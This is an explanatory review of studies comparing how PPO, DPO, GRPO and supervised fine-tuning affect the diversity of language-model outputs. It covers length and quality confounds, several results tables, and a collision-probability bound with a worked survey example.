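A fair comparison would train one SFT model with each method on the same preferences, then compare the results at similar quality and length. Length turns out to be a serious problem. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, trained Llama-7B on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO, PPO and several simpler RL methods, including REINFORCE and a version called RLOO that compares each sample with the average of the others. They measured diversity as the share of word pairs that were distinct:

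| Method | Average length (tokens) | Distinct word pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 0.60 | 32.0% |
| REINFORCE | 47.2 | 0.50 | 55.3% |
| RLOO (four samples) | 60.6 | 0.43 | 64.1% |
| DPO | 104.4 | 0.39 | 61.9% |

The differences in diversity score reflect response length. PPO has the highest score and DPO the lowest, and across all eight runs that Ahmadian and colleagues report, no run with longer responses scored higher than one with shorter responses. Multiplying the score by the average length gives roughly 10 distinct word pairs per response for PPO and 41 for DPO. PPO scored high because its answers were very short, and they also had the lowest win rate.

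A second problem with using these figures is that Ahmadian and colleagues normally evaluated their models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This gives each prompt one fixed response, so the resulting scores cannot measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt vary.

Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024), in *GDPO*, avoided the problem with word counts by using embedding distance. They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on the same Anthropic dialogues, and PPO used a separate reward model with 350 million parameters. Their diversity scores are 100 times the average distance:

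| Method | Average length (tokens) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75 | 54.6 |
| PPO | 80 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 176 | 35.3 |
| IPO | 248 | 32.1 |
| SLiC | 270 | 55.4 |
| CPO | 278 | 55.9 |

PPO reduced the SFT model's diversity by about 6%, and DPO reduced it by 35%. The DPO model's responses were more than twice as long as the PPO model's, but length alone doesn't explain the gap. Models trained with SLiC or with CPO, another method that trains directly on pairs, produced even longer responses and lost no diversity. Kwon and colleagues likewise found no significant link between length and their measure.

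Answer quality is harder to rule out as an explanation for the diversity scores. Answers can vary because they are bad, and PPO's printed samples are weak. One is only "That's great to hear!" in response to a user who writes about feeling much better when drunk. DPO's answers to the same user are longer and more relevant, and responses that stay on topic tend to resemble each other. One of SLiC's samples is degenerate text, which may have raised SLiC's diversity score too.

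Higher temperatures did not let DPO match PPO in both diversity and win rate. At a temperature of 1.5, DPO's diversity reached 50.8, almost the same as PPO's at the normal temperature of 1.0, but its win rate against the dataset's answers fell from 51.8% to 20.6%.

The third comparison is the most recent and the most controlled. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras published it in January 2026, a few months before their Olmo 3 study, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They applied SFT to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, then trained separate copies with DPO, PPO and GRPO. The two RL methods, PPO and GRPO, used a learned reward model and a KL penalty, and all three methods used a coefficient of 0.1.

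The preference pairs compared summaries of Reddit posts, but the researchers measured diversity on 500 news articles, with 16 summaries of each. They also repeated the experiment with different SFT data. In the last row of the table, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the SFT summaries and the chosen responses, this time for news articles. The figures are embedding distances:

| SFT data | After SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
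|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit posts and news | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| News, summarised by the larger model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the first row, PPO narrowed the model slightly more than DPO, and GRPO narrowed it much less. Quality doesn't explain these differences. On news articles, a model judge preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones 58% of the time, PPO's 60% and GRPO's 59%. On Reddit posts, DPO's win rate was 90% and GRPO's was 63%, but PPO's was only 44%, well below the SFT model's 60%, so the PPO run probably went badly.

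The methods rank differently when diversity is measured by wording instead of meaning. In the first row's setting, the length-adjusted distinct n-gram scores were 0.75 for DPO, 0.68 for GRPO and 0.63 for PPO, so DPO's summaries varied most in wording.

The results in the last row are the most favourable to RL. SFT on the larger model's summaries left almost no variety, and DPO restored none of it. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on this data followed a fixed template, beginning with "The article discusses" and continuing with what the author argues or advises, compared with 0.2% of the human summaries. PPO and GRPO more than tripled the embedding distance. GRPO's win rate on news stayed high at 80%, compared with 83% after SFT and 79% after DPO.

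Karouzos and colleagues conclude from results like these that online RL preserves diversity. They suggest this is because the model learns from its own samples and because the KL penalty keeps it from converging on the larger model's templates. The second reason is doubtful here because the reference was the SFT model, which had already learned the templates, so the penalty would have held the policy close to them.

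GRPO kept at least as much semantic diversity as DPO in all four settings, and PPO did so in three. This is some evidence that RL narrows output less than DPO, and Kwon and colleagues' results also support this. The evidence is limited because the comparison did not match the methods for distance from the reference model. DPO's learning rate was ten times higher than RL's, so part of DPO's greater narrowing may come from stronger training.

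The SFT data affected diversity at least as much as the preference method did. Changing the data moved the SFT model's diversity from 0.46 to 0.07, a larger change than the difference between methods in any row. When SFT used human-written news summaries, the choice of method made almost no difference to diversity on news.

### When fine-tuning makes outputs more varied

SFT can restore a model's variety or reduce it, and reducing it can correct a model that is too varied. A September 2026 paper, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tests this by comparing models with the people whose answers they are supposed to match. It measures collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical.

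For example, suppose people split 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers to a survey question. Two random people then agree with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If a model gives the same answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, its collision probability (the chance that two of its answers agree) is 0.665. The ratio of the model's probability to the people's is 1.75, and any ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

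The paper proves that the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than

√KL(p‖q)

where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.25 nats, so the bound allows a difference of up to 0.5, and the actual difference is 0.285. If SFT reduced the KL to 0.01 nats, the difference could be at most 0.1. SFT trains a model to reduce exactly this divergence, so with enough data from the right people, and a model able to fit it, the difference has to shrink.

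With limited data, a model's collision probability (the chance that two sampled answers match) can be too high or too low. Random errors in the learned probabilities raise it on average, because it depends on the squares of those probabilities. But a model can also start out spreading its answers too widely, and a small dataset may not correct that.

The researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen, on answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four came close to 1. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar the programs' structures were instead of looking for exact matches. These ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and training moved them towards 1.

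These results can be reconciled with the Olmo 3 measurements. SFT moves a model's diversity towards that of its training data, and the Think line's data came from only two models. When the Instruct line then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, it regained some of the diversity that the Think stage had removed.
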